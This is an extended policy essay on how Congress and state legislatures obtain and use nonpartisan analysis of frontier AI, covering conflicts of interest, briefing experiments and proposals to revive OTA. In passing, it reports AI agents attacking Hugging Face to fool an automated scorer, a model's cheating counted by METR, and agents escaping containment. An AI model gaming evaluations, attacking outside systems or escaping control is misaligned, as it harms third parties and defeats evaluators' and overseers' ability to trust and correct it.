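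TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for openness in medical research, listed the framing of the question among the ways a sponsor can influence a result. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival in a trial that is otherwise run perfectly. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, in which case some of the difference between their results and those of other trials would not be bias.

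TranspariMED's summary of Cochrane's evidence would have left readers too sure of a claim that suited its campaign. It reported that company-sponsored studies routinely show greater benefits and less harm. Cochrane's evidence on benefits was fairly good, but its estimate for harms came from only four papers and was so uncertain that sponsorship could have made favourable results either more or less common.

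An AI developer that pays for a test of its own product, or provides the access the test requires, is in the same basic position as a drug company that sponsors a trial of its own drug. Some protections are weaker in AI, because medical researchers usually have to register a trial's main outcome in advance and AI testers mostly do not. I would be surprised if sponsorship had no effect on the results of AI tests.

 

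But the figures 1.27 and 1.34 are for medicine, and nobody has made a comparable count for AI. It is also unclear which way a sponsor would bias a report, because a developer wants its model to look powerful to investors and harmless to legislators.

A legislature's report is also more like a review of other people's studies than like a single trial. *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, examined medical reviews for both company funding and authors' financial ties. A legislature should ask about both, since an author can own shares in a developer that did not fund the report.

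### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them; no earlier model had solved more than about 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the work, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

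OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set for its own checks. Epoch also said its contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch got a score of about 10 per cent when it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, Epoch had changed the set of problems, and OpenAI may have let its version compute for longer. A legislator who cited the 25 per cent score in December would have been relying on a company's test of its own model, using problems that the company had paid for and mostly seen, and would have had no reason to suspect this before the disclosure.

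### Contractors with other clients

Contractors can have a conflict of interest even if no company pays for the report. A firm that sells safety tests to developers would profit if a committee made such tests compulsory, so it is a poor choice to advise the committee on whether to require them. A firm that hopes for future work from a developer has a reason to avoid criticizing that developer in its report.

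In 2022, for example, the House Oversight Committee reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the Food and Drug Administration and opioid manufacturers, some of them at the same time. McKinsey replied that it had not advised the agency on particular drugs. The agency should have known about the overlap before it signed the contracts, whether or not the overlap changed any advice.

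A legislature can ask bidders to list their recent clients and to report new ones during the contract. Excluding every firm with an AI client would leave few firms that know the subject. A more workable rule might bar contractors from questions where a particular answer would bring them business, and assign those questions to permanent staff.

### The California report

Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed the stricter frontier AI bill, SB 1047. He had therefore just rejected the legislature's answer to the question he was asking. He requested help with supporting the use of generative AI as well as with guardrails against "material risks".

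Newsom chose three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Twenty others contributed, all from the same three institutions, though one also worked at Harvard. The opening pages give everyone's institution and include a statement that they acted independently, but list no shareholdings, company funding or consulting work.

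Several of them had interests that readers might want to know about. Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up, and had published a column against SB 1047 the month before Newsom asked for her help. Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the group, had co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for AI models. These facts were already public, and neither company was among the largest frontier developers. The interests do not show that anyone biased a conclusion, but a page listing them would have saved readers from having to search.

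The group's draft also had 24 named reviewers. Ten were at Berkeley, which is a lot for an outside check on a project that a Berkeley dean helped lead. But the reviewers held a range of views. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, had publicly supported SB 1047.

The report did not argue for or against any bill. Its most important assumption was that evidence includes simulations, forecasts and lessons from other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. Bommasani and colleagues counted all of these because the science of testing AI is immature. This seems right for a technology that changes so fast, but it favours action, since a reader who accepted only observed harms would have found much less reason to regulate. The report also compared AI developers with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which had hidden what they knew about the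 dangers of their products. That comparison is almost enough by itself to make a case for outside checks.

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. It received more than 60, with academia, industry and non-profit groups each supplying at least a quarter. Some objected that AI companies were more cooperative than tobacco companies had been, and that the historical cases left out policies that failed. Others complained that the draft proposed a system for reporting "adverse events" without defining the term precisely. Commenters disagreed on whether a law should use the computing power used to train a model to decide which developers it covers.

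In the final version, published on 17 June, the group added new evidence of risks, a discussion of rewards for good conduct as well as penalties, and a warning that rules forcing companies to disclose information might face free-speech challenges. It recommended starting with a narrow definition of an adverse event, so that officials would not get more reports than they could handle, and argued more strongly against relying on computing power alone. It also paid more attention to how developers use models internally, which seems wise after the attack on Hugging Face.

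These changes do not all favour one side, which counts against the idea that industry captured the report. But the group summarised the comments without saying who had made them, and promised not to publish individual responses. A reader therefore can't tell whether the free-speech warning came from a law professor or from a developer that wanted to avoid disclosure. Some commenters also doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI. The group treated that as outside its scope, although a legislator would surely want an answer.

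Many people will have learned about the report from summaries. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) accurately describes principles for "evidence-based" legislation that balances safety and innovation, but someone who read only that description would not know how broadly the group defined evidence.

### Which safeguards work?

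Disclosing an author's interests is easy, and a legislature should insist on it, but it helps less than people tend to hope. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the legislature knows the expert's bias exactly and still gets only three messages. Knowing that an author has a stake gives the legislature reason to be cautious, but it does not supply the facts the author left out.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The participants were strangers playing for small sums, and an analyst who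 expects to work with the same committee for years has more to lose from exaggerating. Disclosure rules also need enforcement, and TranspariMED reports that medical journals often fail to enforce their own rules on disclosing a sponsor's role.

The theory gives more support to balanced panels, provided that the members' biases are actually opposed. A panel with a developer, an investor and a trade association may look varied but still lean one way. OTA's taggants panel included police and pilots as well as gunpowder makers, so each side could challenge the other's claims. Panel members also need time to reply to each other, because rebuttal allowed the experts in Krishna and Morgan's model to reveal more.

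When both parties request a report together, it is harder for either one to frame the question in its own favor. The result is also harder to dismiss, because each party has already agreed that the question was fair. But the parties may reach agreement by leaving out whatever divides them. Congress could easily agree on a study of frontier AI that avoided state laws, for example, but the study would not be much use. Joint requests also don't correct a bias that both parties share, such as a wish to keep developers in the country.

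Publishing a report's terms of reference takes almost no money or effort. The terms should state the exact question, who funded the work, who can redact or approve the text, and which evidence the analysts did not get. METR's notices about its agreements with OpenAI disclose much of this, which is why outsiders can judge how independent its work was. Setting the release date in advance would also help, since people would notice if somebody held a report back until after a vote.

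Dissents let a team publish a clear finding without pretending that everyone agrees. OTA handled the industry's objection to taggants this way. But one dissenter can make a question look evenly split, so authors should say how many panel members held each view and what evidence would change their minds.

Independent replication is the strongest safeguard when the dispute is about a measurement. Repeating a test can expose a flattering choice that a careful reading of the report would miss. Cochrane's findings suggest this matters, because standard checks on how researchers ran a trial did not explain the sponsors' advantage. An outside team could recount METR's results if it had the records of each attempt, but repeating the whole evaluation would require OpenAI's permission and a working copy of the model. A legislature could require developers to preserve the records and the model for a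 few years. It could not afford to replicate everything, so it should choose the few measurements on which a bill depends.

### Bimber's argument

These safeguards depend on somebody wanting to use them. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the structure of Congress can give analysts that motive. An expert in the executive branch usually serves one boss and gains by supporting the boss's policy. OTA served many committees, with members from both parties who wanted different things. If it had taken one side, it would have lost the other's support, so neutrality was its best strategy for survival.

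The argument doesn't depend on analysts being unusually virtuous. It also explains why an office that serves a whole legislature might behave differently from a minister's advisers, even if it hires the same people. But the incentive weakens when one party holds power for a long time, as the Democrats did in the House until 1995, because the analysts then have less to fear from the minority. The incentive also reduces only partisan bias. If members of both parties get most of their information from the same developers, an office could satisfy them all while repeating the developers' mistakes.

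The usual objection to serving both parties is that it rewards bland analysis. An analyst who wants to avoid complaints can choose a safe subject, list options without comparing them, and describe every disagreement as a matter for further research, but the resulting report won't help anyone decide.

OTA's record suggests that analysts are tempted to avoid findings that hurt somebody, but don't always do so. Its findings on polygraphs and taggants both hurt somebody's interests. Its missile defence paper lost it support among conservatives, which gave analysts some reason to be more careful afterwards. Members can counter this caution by asking for findings that could turn out to be wrong. "Experts disagree about whether company safeguards work" is safe to write in any year, but both parties can check an estimate of how often a particular safeguard would fail if it includes a range and the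 assumptions behind it.

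## Do legislators use nonpartisan analysis?

Legislators use research in three main ways, according to a 2023 systematic review by Ouimet and colleagues that Bennett summarises. In instrumental use, research changes a decision, as OTA's polygraph findings did when Congress restricted employers' use of lie detectors. Conceptual use changes how a legislator understands a problem, perhaps long before any vote. For example, a member who learns that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to fool an automated scorer may start to see badly designed tests as a safety problem. Symbolic use, which some researchers call tactical, supports a position the legislator already holds. Democrats did this when they posted copies of the withdrawn CRS tax report during the 2012 campaign.

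One report can have all three uses, and outsiders often can't tell them apart. OTA's report on taggants may have changed some members' minds and given others an excuse, and Congress's refusal to require taggants is consistent with either use. Ouimet and colleagues also found uses particular to legislatures, such as checking facts, judging whether a policy is feasible and helping members reach a consensus.

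### Why citations and surveys mislead

Citations are easy to count, but they miss much of the use that matters. If a member drops a bad clause after reading a confidential CRS memo, no citation records it. Citations can also overstate use, because a member who cites a study in a speech may have looked for it after deciding how to vote. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) suggests that citations may mostly reveal whether policymakers think science helps their argument. The congressional documents it covers also include witnesses' prepared statements, so a citation might come from a witness whom no member listened to.

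Satisfaction surveys have a different weakness. Calling a report useful takes no effort, and even a reader who means it may not do anything differently. The New Republic reports that in a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of the respondents called OTA "very" useful and none called it "not useful". In 1993 two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, concluded that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, but Congress closed it two years later.

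Newer surveys ask more precise questions. *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, by Long, Green and colleagues, describes a questionnaire given to 80 congressional staff about how they used research, how much they valued it and how often they dealt with researchers. It notes that researchers had mostly tested such surveys outside Congress. Even a good questionnaire depends on staff remembering why their office did something and being willing to say so. GAO's counts of its consultations show that staff wanted advice, but not what they did with it.

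### Briefings in a state legislature

Experiments can show more, because the researcher randomly assigns who gets the analysis. *Legislating while Learning* (2018) reports an experiment that Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, ran while interning for the veterans' caucus of a southern state legislature. He randomly chose four of 16 pending bills on veterans' affairs for each of 76 legislators, then briefed each legislator individually. For each bill, he brought a short report on the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. He left out what other politicians and interest groups wanted, and told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

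Legislators cosponsored (publicly added their names to) 13.5 per cent of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1 per cent of those he had not. This is an increase of more than 60 per cent, though from a low base, and amounts to about one extra cosponsorship for every five meetings.

The briefings mostly affected legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer estimated this inclination from how often a legislator had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Among legislators with an average inclination, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent, but it made little difference to those who rarely supported that sponsor. Zelizer points out that better information can therefore push the two sides further apart.

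One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings on it were critical. Among legislators who had not heard about the error, 93 per cent voted for the bill, and support was 17 percentage points lower among those who had. Zelizer finds it reassuring that a flaw could put legislators off. But the sponsor corrected the error between the briefings and the vote, so some members may have withheld support because of a problem that no longer existed. The result comes from a single bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards, so it is only suggestive. Still, it suggests that members may vote on outdated information if they are briefed on a draft and not updated when it changes.

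Veterans' bills were also an easy case. Hardly anyone opposes veterans, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented them, so legislators probably heard few competing accounts. A nonpartisan analyst who briefs Congress on frontier AI has to compete with AI companies' lobbyists.

The legislature had earlier lost its joint committee on veterans' affairs, an in-house source of expertise. After the committee closed, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall similarly. Members may have been less willing to support bills they knew less about, but the committee may also have been recruiting cosponsors.

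### The same facts from an advocate

In 2016, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer tested whether it matters who briefs legislators. They randomly assigned 81 members of the same chamber to be briefed by a caucus staffer, a citizen advocate or nobody (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). The advocate was a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators. He and the staffer gave the same information in person.

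Legislators supported 26.7 per cent of the bills the staffer covered, 13.5 per cent of those the advocate covered and 16.3 per cent of the rest. The staffer's figure is high partly because, by chance, he covered two popular bills unusually often. After allowing for differences between bills, Camp and colleagues estimated that the staffer raised support by 4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1) and that the advocate lowered it by 1.2 points (standard error 2.1). Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and the gap between them could also be due to chance.

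The paper concludes that legislators respond to information from staff but are cautious when it comes from lobbyists. The earlier experiment supports the conclusion about staff, since its effect was about the same size and more precisely measured. But both experiments used the same staffer, an intern who was apparently Zelizer himself, so some of the effect may be due to legislators liking him. In three further experiments in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly any did, whether or not they were sent information about the funding.

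### Linking researchers with Congress

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* reports what Crowley, Scott and colleagues believe was the first randomised trial of this kind in Congress. It began in 2019 and covered 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. The design drew on two models of research use from the sociologist Carol Weiss, which start from the policymaker's problem and rely on continuing conversation. In half of the offices, a policy associate asked staff what they were working on in child and family policy and what evidence they needed. The team then arranged meetings with suitable researchers, who could write briefs, testify or comment on a draft bill. The other offices received only research-based material that was already public.

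Staff in the linked offices later rated research 7 per cent more valuable for understanding issues than staff in the other offices did, but not significantly more valuable for making particular decisions or defending a position. In the first six months, 23 per cent more of the linked offices introduced a child or family bill that mentioned research.

The change in the bills is better evidence than the survey answers, because staff who have just received free help may praise research out of politeness. But Crowley and colleagues counted a bill as using research even if it only called for new studies. The draft Great American AI Act would probably have qualified, because it ordered three studies from GAO. A bill can also cite research purely to persuade, which the programme was not trying to encourage. The team was testing its own programme, so an independent replication would be useful.

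In one trial on AI policy, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information about AI policy, some received a story, and the rest received only background on the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), emails that framed AI as an ethical problem did as well with both parties as those that stressed economic competition.

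The trial counted clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, as engagement. It therefore measured who paid attention, which comes before any of the three kinds of use. The trial took place in late 2021, according to The Living Library, about a year before ChatGPT launched. Most legislators now know that frontier AI exists, but a briefing on it has to compete with many other emails on the subject.

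### Do the parties read the same research?

If nonpartisan analysis were widely used, one might expect the two parties to cite much of the same research. Furnas and colleagues examined 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 publications from 121 ideological think tanks. The share of documents citing at least one scientific paper rose from under 20 per cent in 1995 to more than 35 per cent in 2020. But documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control, and the two parties seldom cited the same papers:

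| Papers counted | Cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| All cited papers | 5–6% | about 12–13% |
| Cited at least twice in congressional documents | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Cited at least twice by think tanks | 20.5% | 50.6% |

Different priorities explain only part of the gap, because it also appears in documents with nearly identical titles. Furnas and colleagues compared papers on the minimum wage from a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank. The left-leaning think tank mostly cited research on who gains from a higher wage, while the right-leaning one cited research on jobs. Only one of the 62 studies they cited appeared in both think tanks' papers.

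Republicans may use kinds of evidence that the databases miss, so these figures don't prove that they use less of it. However, a preliminary check of hearing witnesses did not find Republicans relying more on people from outside universities and research bodies. Scientists in the United States are also mostly Democrats and may choose questions that interest Democratic politicians. When Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, citations will probably rise, but that won't show that members have become better at using analysis.

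Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that papers cited by both sides tend to be older, more prominent and less likely to be preprints (papers released before peer review). In computer science, both sides cited the same paper only 20 to 25 per cent as often as chance would predict, compared with about half as often in economics. The congressional data stop before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how the parties treat research on frontier AI. But much of that research is new and has not been peer reviewed, so it lacks two of the usual features of work that both sides cite.

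### What makes use more likely

*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, by Scott, Collier and colleagues, summarises earlier research as showing that policymakers use evidence most when it is timely, relevant, brief and well presented, and when they can discuss it with someone. The experiments support some parts of this list better than others.

Good evidence supports personal contact with legislators and their staff. Every legislator whom Zelizer approached agreed to a meeting, a reach that few written reports could match. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence in an earlier pilot of the Crowley and Scott programme. Staff evidently had questions that they had not been putting to researchers. But contact alone isn't enough, since the citizen advocate also met legislators in person and had no detectable effect.

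Brevity seems necessary but has little effect on its own. Zelizer's reports were short, but so were the one-page sheets that the college lobbyists emailed without success. None of these trials compared a short report with a long one on the same subject.

Trust matters more as a subject becomes more partisan. Bennett says legislators are more likely to use evidence if they know and trust whoever provides it, and he cites a suggestion by Ouimet and colleagues that legislatures need a "neutral strike force" to assess research quickly. Bennett runs such a service, so he has a stake in the idea, but people in other legislatures have reached a similar view. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, every interviewee thought independent research agencies would do the most to increase the use of evidence in state health policy. One complained that bill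 ideas came from lobbyists and wished academics would call more often.

A source's reputation with each party can limit how much legislators trust its analysis. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 61 per cent rated the National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy, compared with 23 per cent of Republicans. For the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the figures were 41 and 8 per cent. GAO relies on the Academies to help it find experts, and the Association has placed AI fellows in the Senate, so some Republicans may discount advice from GAO or the fellows before reading it. To get both parties to use its work, an analysis service should probably recruit reviewers through other channels too.

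Discussion across parties may also help. In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan caucus of new legislators discussed randomly selected bills at its meetings. Normally, legislators were less likely to support a bill from the other party, even when they and its sponsor had similar voting records. Discussion nearly eliminated this gap, and cosponsorship rose most among legislators outside the sponsor's party. One-to-one briefings, by contrast, had mainly influenced people who already agreed. For a contested AI bill, a joint briefing for both parties' staff might therefore be more effective than separate ones, though nobody has tested this in Congress.

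### Incentives or information?

A sceptic could accept these results and still doubt that Congress would benefit from more analysis. Legislators already have more information than they can read. Becoming an expert takes time that a member could spend raising money or helping constituents, and few voters will notice the difference. If party leaders have already decided to support a bill, a member who learns that it is flawed mostly gains a hard choice between voting for it anyway and defying them.

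Members' complaints about being uninformed fit this view. Zelizer recounts that Dean Heller and Mitch McConnell, both Republicans, objected that Congress had too little time to study the Affordable Care Act, then voted for a hastily drafted tax bill in 2017. Jon Tester, a Democrat, voted for the lengthy health act but complained about receiving the 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. All three seem to have minded the lack of time mainly when they disliked the bill.

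The fight over AI chips is a newer example. Several bills to restrict sales to China were already circulating when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive broke in autumn 2026. Lau and colleagues report that in November the scandal gave new momentum to a push to add such limits to the annual defence bill, which the leaders of both parties in the House backed. The scandal did not change what the chips could do. But new facts played some part, since a House committee chair also released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers.

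Information can influence what legislators do, although the sceptical case is strong for votes that party leaders control. Zelizer's briefings changed which bills legislators cosponsored, even though the legislators had the same voters and party leaders whether or not he briefed them. His observational data allow a rough comparison with the electoral incentive to support veterans' bills. The House member with the fewest veterans in their district cosponsored about 7 per cent of these bills, and the member with the median number cosponsored 14 per cent. That gap is only slightly larger than the effect of a briefing.

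Analysis probably matters most before legislators commit to a position. A member who has said nothing in public can change their mind without embarrassment, and a sponsor can still alter a definition before allies and donors have endorsed it. Camp and colleagues suggest that their lobbyists failed partly because the content of the bills was largely settled by the time they arrived. But legislators also look for help late, and analysis can still help those who are undecided. Zelizer found that the effect of his briefings spread to legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed, but only for bills that reached the floor, when members had to vote. None of these experiments directly compared early and late analysis.

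### Where frontier AI stood in late 2026

Opinions on frontier AI had not yet settled along party lines. The FRONTIER Act began with a sponsor from each party, the new AI caucus in the House has members from both, and legislators from both objected when the federal testing centre stopped publishing. Many politicians also had little experience of the technology. The New Republic cites an Axios report from September in which more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they rarely or never used AI. That is weak evidence that they had open minds, because people can hold firm views about things they don't use. But Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more with the emails in their study, which suggests that newcomers are at least willing to listen.

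It may soon become harder for analysis to change members' minds. According to Lau and colleagues, an NBC exit poll in November found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Members now have a stronger reason to take a public position and keep to it. Trahan was already considering moving the FRONTIER Act forward without Obernolte.

Members' positions are most fixed on whether federal law should override state law, so another report is unlikely to change many votes on that. But few members have a public position on when a competent developer should notice that its agents have escaped, what an outside auditor can detect, or how much human involvement counts as "little" when AI systems build new models. Analysis could still change the law on these points, since a member can accept a better definition without breaking a promise to voters.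 Trahan's rewrite could settle some of these points early in 2027, whereas a full GAO assessment requested in December 2026 would probably not be ready before the end of 2027.

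## Would a new central office duplicate existing work, and which designs avoid that?

GAO and CRS already advise Congress on AI, so anyone who proposes a third office has to explain what it would do that they don't. Ron Packard raised duplication as an objection to OTA in 1995, and opponents of a new office still do. The question is fair, but people use the word "duplication" for situations that have little in common.

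Duplication is wasteful when two bodies answer the same question without knowing it. An aide might ask CRS which developers a draft bill covers while another member's aide asks GAO. Nobody can say how often this happens, because CRS keeps its answers private. CRS handled 62,769 confidential requests in fiscal 2018, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), whose researchers had trouble assessing that work because of the confidentiality.

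A legislature may also want two answers to the same question so it can check one against the other. When the explosives industry and ATF gave very different costs for taggants, OTA traced part of the gap to unclear wording in the bill, a problem that a single estimate would have hidden.

Finally, two bodies can do different work on the same topic. GAO published a two-page summary on AI agents in September 2025, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025). A full study of how developers can contain agents during testing would repeat very little of that summary. Similar names can also mislead. In March 2026, Wilson (2026) asked House appropriators for a "Congressional Capacity and Technology Office", which sounds like a new OTA but would mostly help Congress use AI itself.

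### When a second estimate is worth paying for

Suppose an office estimates how often a safeguard fails, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. A second office makes its own estimate, which is equally accurate, and a committee averages the two. If each estimate has error variance σ² and the errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is

(σ² + σ² + 2*r*σ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + *r*) / 2.

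| Correlation between the errors | Share of the variance left | Typical error of the average | Typical gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50% | 7.1 points | 14.1 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | 8.7 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.8 | 90% | 9.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 10 points | 0 |

Two offices that rely on the same developer's account are probably close to the 0.8 row. If the developer's logs omit half of the failures, both offices will underestimate the failure rate, however carefully they work. Adding more offices would hardly help, because ten would still leave 82 per cent of the variance and no number could bring it below 80 per cent.

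Better evidence can reduce error much more than a second office can. If the two offices' errors have a correlation of 0.8, four-fifths of each office's error variance comes from a source they share. Obtaining records that halved the shared part would leave one office with 60 per cent of its original variance, while adding a second office would leave 90 per cent.

At a correlation of 0.8, shown in the last column of the table, the two estimates typically differ by only about 6 points, although each is typically wrong by 10. Another danger, then, is that a committee might take their agreement as confirmation when both offices have made the same mistake.

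The second office also has to be nearly as accurate as the first. At the same correlation, a simple average of the two estimates is less accurate than the first estimate alone if the second office's typical error is more than about 11 per cent larger than the first's. The committee could give the less accurate estimate less weight, but it would have to know which one that was.

These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the correlation for analysis of frontier AI. The formula also leaves out some benefits of a second look. Another team working from METR's records could question how METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, even without new data. Analysts also don't average their readings of a bill, so a second reader who finds a loophole is useful whatever the first one found.

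A second estimate seems worth paying for when a provision depends on a number and the second team can use different evidence, such as its own tests or the federal testing centre's results. Otherwise, a quick review of the first team's work costs much less and will probably find most of the mistakes a second estimate would find.

### Where GAO and CRS overlap

The table compares the two agencies' work with what a new office could add on frontier AI.

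| Kind of help | CRS | GAO | Room for a new office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | Main provider, for every member | Some, through technical consultations | Little, except on very technical questions |
| Comments on a bill | Strong on existing law | Strong on technical definitions, sometimes within a day | Some, because GAO has few frontier AI specialists |
| Full technology assessment | None | Main provider, usually taking a year or more | Direct overlap in method, but GAO has left important subjects uncovered |
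| Horizon scanning | Informal, at most two legislative cycles ahead | Two papers since 2024, neither on frontier AI | A clear gap |
| Hands-on testing | None | Laboratory tests of ordinary products, but none of frontier models | The largest gap, and the most expensive to fill |

In 2019 Mark Takano and Sean Casten, who supported reviving OTA, said that "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates", according to the American Institute of Physics report *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*. That division of roles made more sense then than it does now, because GAO has since started its horizon-scanning series. GAO told Duffany that it planned to publish a paper in the series every year, but the second came 17 months after the first.

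GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that his team could "meet almost any congressional S&T need". That is nearly true of the types of product GAO offers, which include everything in the table except tests of frontier models. It is less true of the subjects those products cover. For example, GAO has no existing full assessment of how well developers can contain their agents, though a committee could request one.

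A new office could avoid most overlap by concentrating on horizon scanning, difficult questions about frontier models, and eventually some testing. It would overlap most if it tried to be a second Congressional Research Service.

### What the 2019 review concluded

Congress ordered the review in its spending law for fiscal 2019, which told CRS to hire the National Academy of Public Administration to study what scientific help Congress already had, whether it needed a separate body such as OTA, and whether such a body would duplicate existing services. CRS had an interest in the outcome of the study it commissioned, because a new body could compete with it, though there is no sign that this affected the findings. GAO also had an interest. Its head, Gene Dodaro, told Congress at a budget hearing that GAO was ready to take on OTA's responsibilities, AIP reports.

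The five-member panel had a research team that interviewed 127 people, including legislators, congressional staff, former OTA employees and officials at GAO and CRS. Many congressional offices didn't reply or said they were too busy. The panel judged that CRS generally met the demand for quick answers and that GAO met the demand for full assessments. It found the gaps in between, and in horizon scanning. It then rated three options:

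| Option | Feasibility (cost and time to set up) | Viability (political durability and risk of duplication) | Desirability (how well it meets Congress's needs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and CRS | High | High | Medium |
| Create a new agency | Medium | Low | High |
| Strengthen both and add a science adviser's office | Medium | High | High |

The panel gave most weight to desirability and recommended the adviser's office. The adviser would scan for new developments, help each major committee hire at least one scientific specialist, and lead a council where GAO, CRS and the National Academies could agree on who was doing what. The panel wanted an independent review of the new arrangement after two years.

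The panel's low rating of a new agency is limited evidence that the agency would duplicate existing work. The panel gave a single mark for duplication and political durability, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed. The agency it envisioned would have filled gaps, leaving full assessments to GAO and most quick answers to CRS. The panel still saw a greater risk of overlap because three agencies would be active in one field. But it gave a high mark to the adviser's office, which would also have been a third body.

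The panel was also generous in rating the new agency's desirability high, because it had no record to judge and assumed the agency would perform well.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Academy said it had not evaluated bringing back OTA because Congress had been building up GAO's capability since 2002. The Academy's review is less clear on this, since a footnote describes the new agency as a re-funded OTA. Either way, the panel did not compare an updated OTA in any detail with the expanding GAO.

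The review's best argument is that a technology office would be easy to abolish even if it duplicated no existing work. Congress can't complete its annual budget resolution without the Congressional Budget Office's analysis, or a tax bill without its Joint Committee on Taxation. But it can pass a law on technology without consulting a technology office, so legislators can abolish such an office without disrupting their own work.

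Congress expanded GAO's technology team instead of creating the adviser's office. The House also tried to revive OTA. In a letter requesting $6 million for OTA, Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) write that the House Appropriations Committee approved the same sum in its fiscal 2020 bill, but the final law omitted the money.

### A larger team at GAO

Expanding STAA, GAO's technology team, would be the easiest option, because it needs only money. GAO would still set the team's programme. Extra staff could specialise in frontier AI and start work without waiting for Congress to design an institution.

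The National Academy of Public Administration found no reason why one agency could not do both audits and technology assessments. The usual objection is that auditors look back at what agencies did, while technology assessment has to look ahead. The academy recommended a separate group within the GAO team for forward-looking studies, because the same specialists also help with audits and may have to put assessments aside. According to Duffany, Senator Charles Grassley defended OTA in 1995 partly by pointing out that only 4 per cent of GAO's staff had doctorates, compared with 58 per cent at OTA. That comparison is out of date, because 48 per cent of the GAO staff who worked on technology assessments had a doctorate in science or technology by 2019.

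This design is the least likely to duplicate work, because one set of managers can see every project and GAO already has arrangements with CRS to avoid overlap. But shared management also limits the design's value as a check, since two teams under the same head are unlikely to publish conflicting answers.

The greatest harm to a larger team could come from a dispute unrelated to its work. When House appropriators proposed halving GAO's budget in 2025, Dodaro listed what he would have to stop. The list, as Duffany quotes it, includes all technical assistance, committee requests already under way, and the loan of GAO staff to committees unless a law required it. These are almost everything GAO does to help a member write an AI bill.

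Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute has argued for a separate budget line for technology assessment. Congress could create one within GAO, which would let appropriators cut audit funding without cutting the science team's. It would also make the science team easier to single out for cuts.

### The Congressional Office of Technology

On 29 October 2026 five House members introduced H.R. 10946, which would amend the 1972 Act to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology (Rep. Takano's office (2026)). Takano leads the bill, with Democrats Sean Casten, Bill Foster and Don Beyer and Republican Jay Obernolte.

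A bipartisan board of senators and representatives would set research priorities and approve major assessments, according to MeriTalk. Individual members and committees could get technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to answer their requests within 14 calendar days. It would also scan for new developments and publish its finished assessments.

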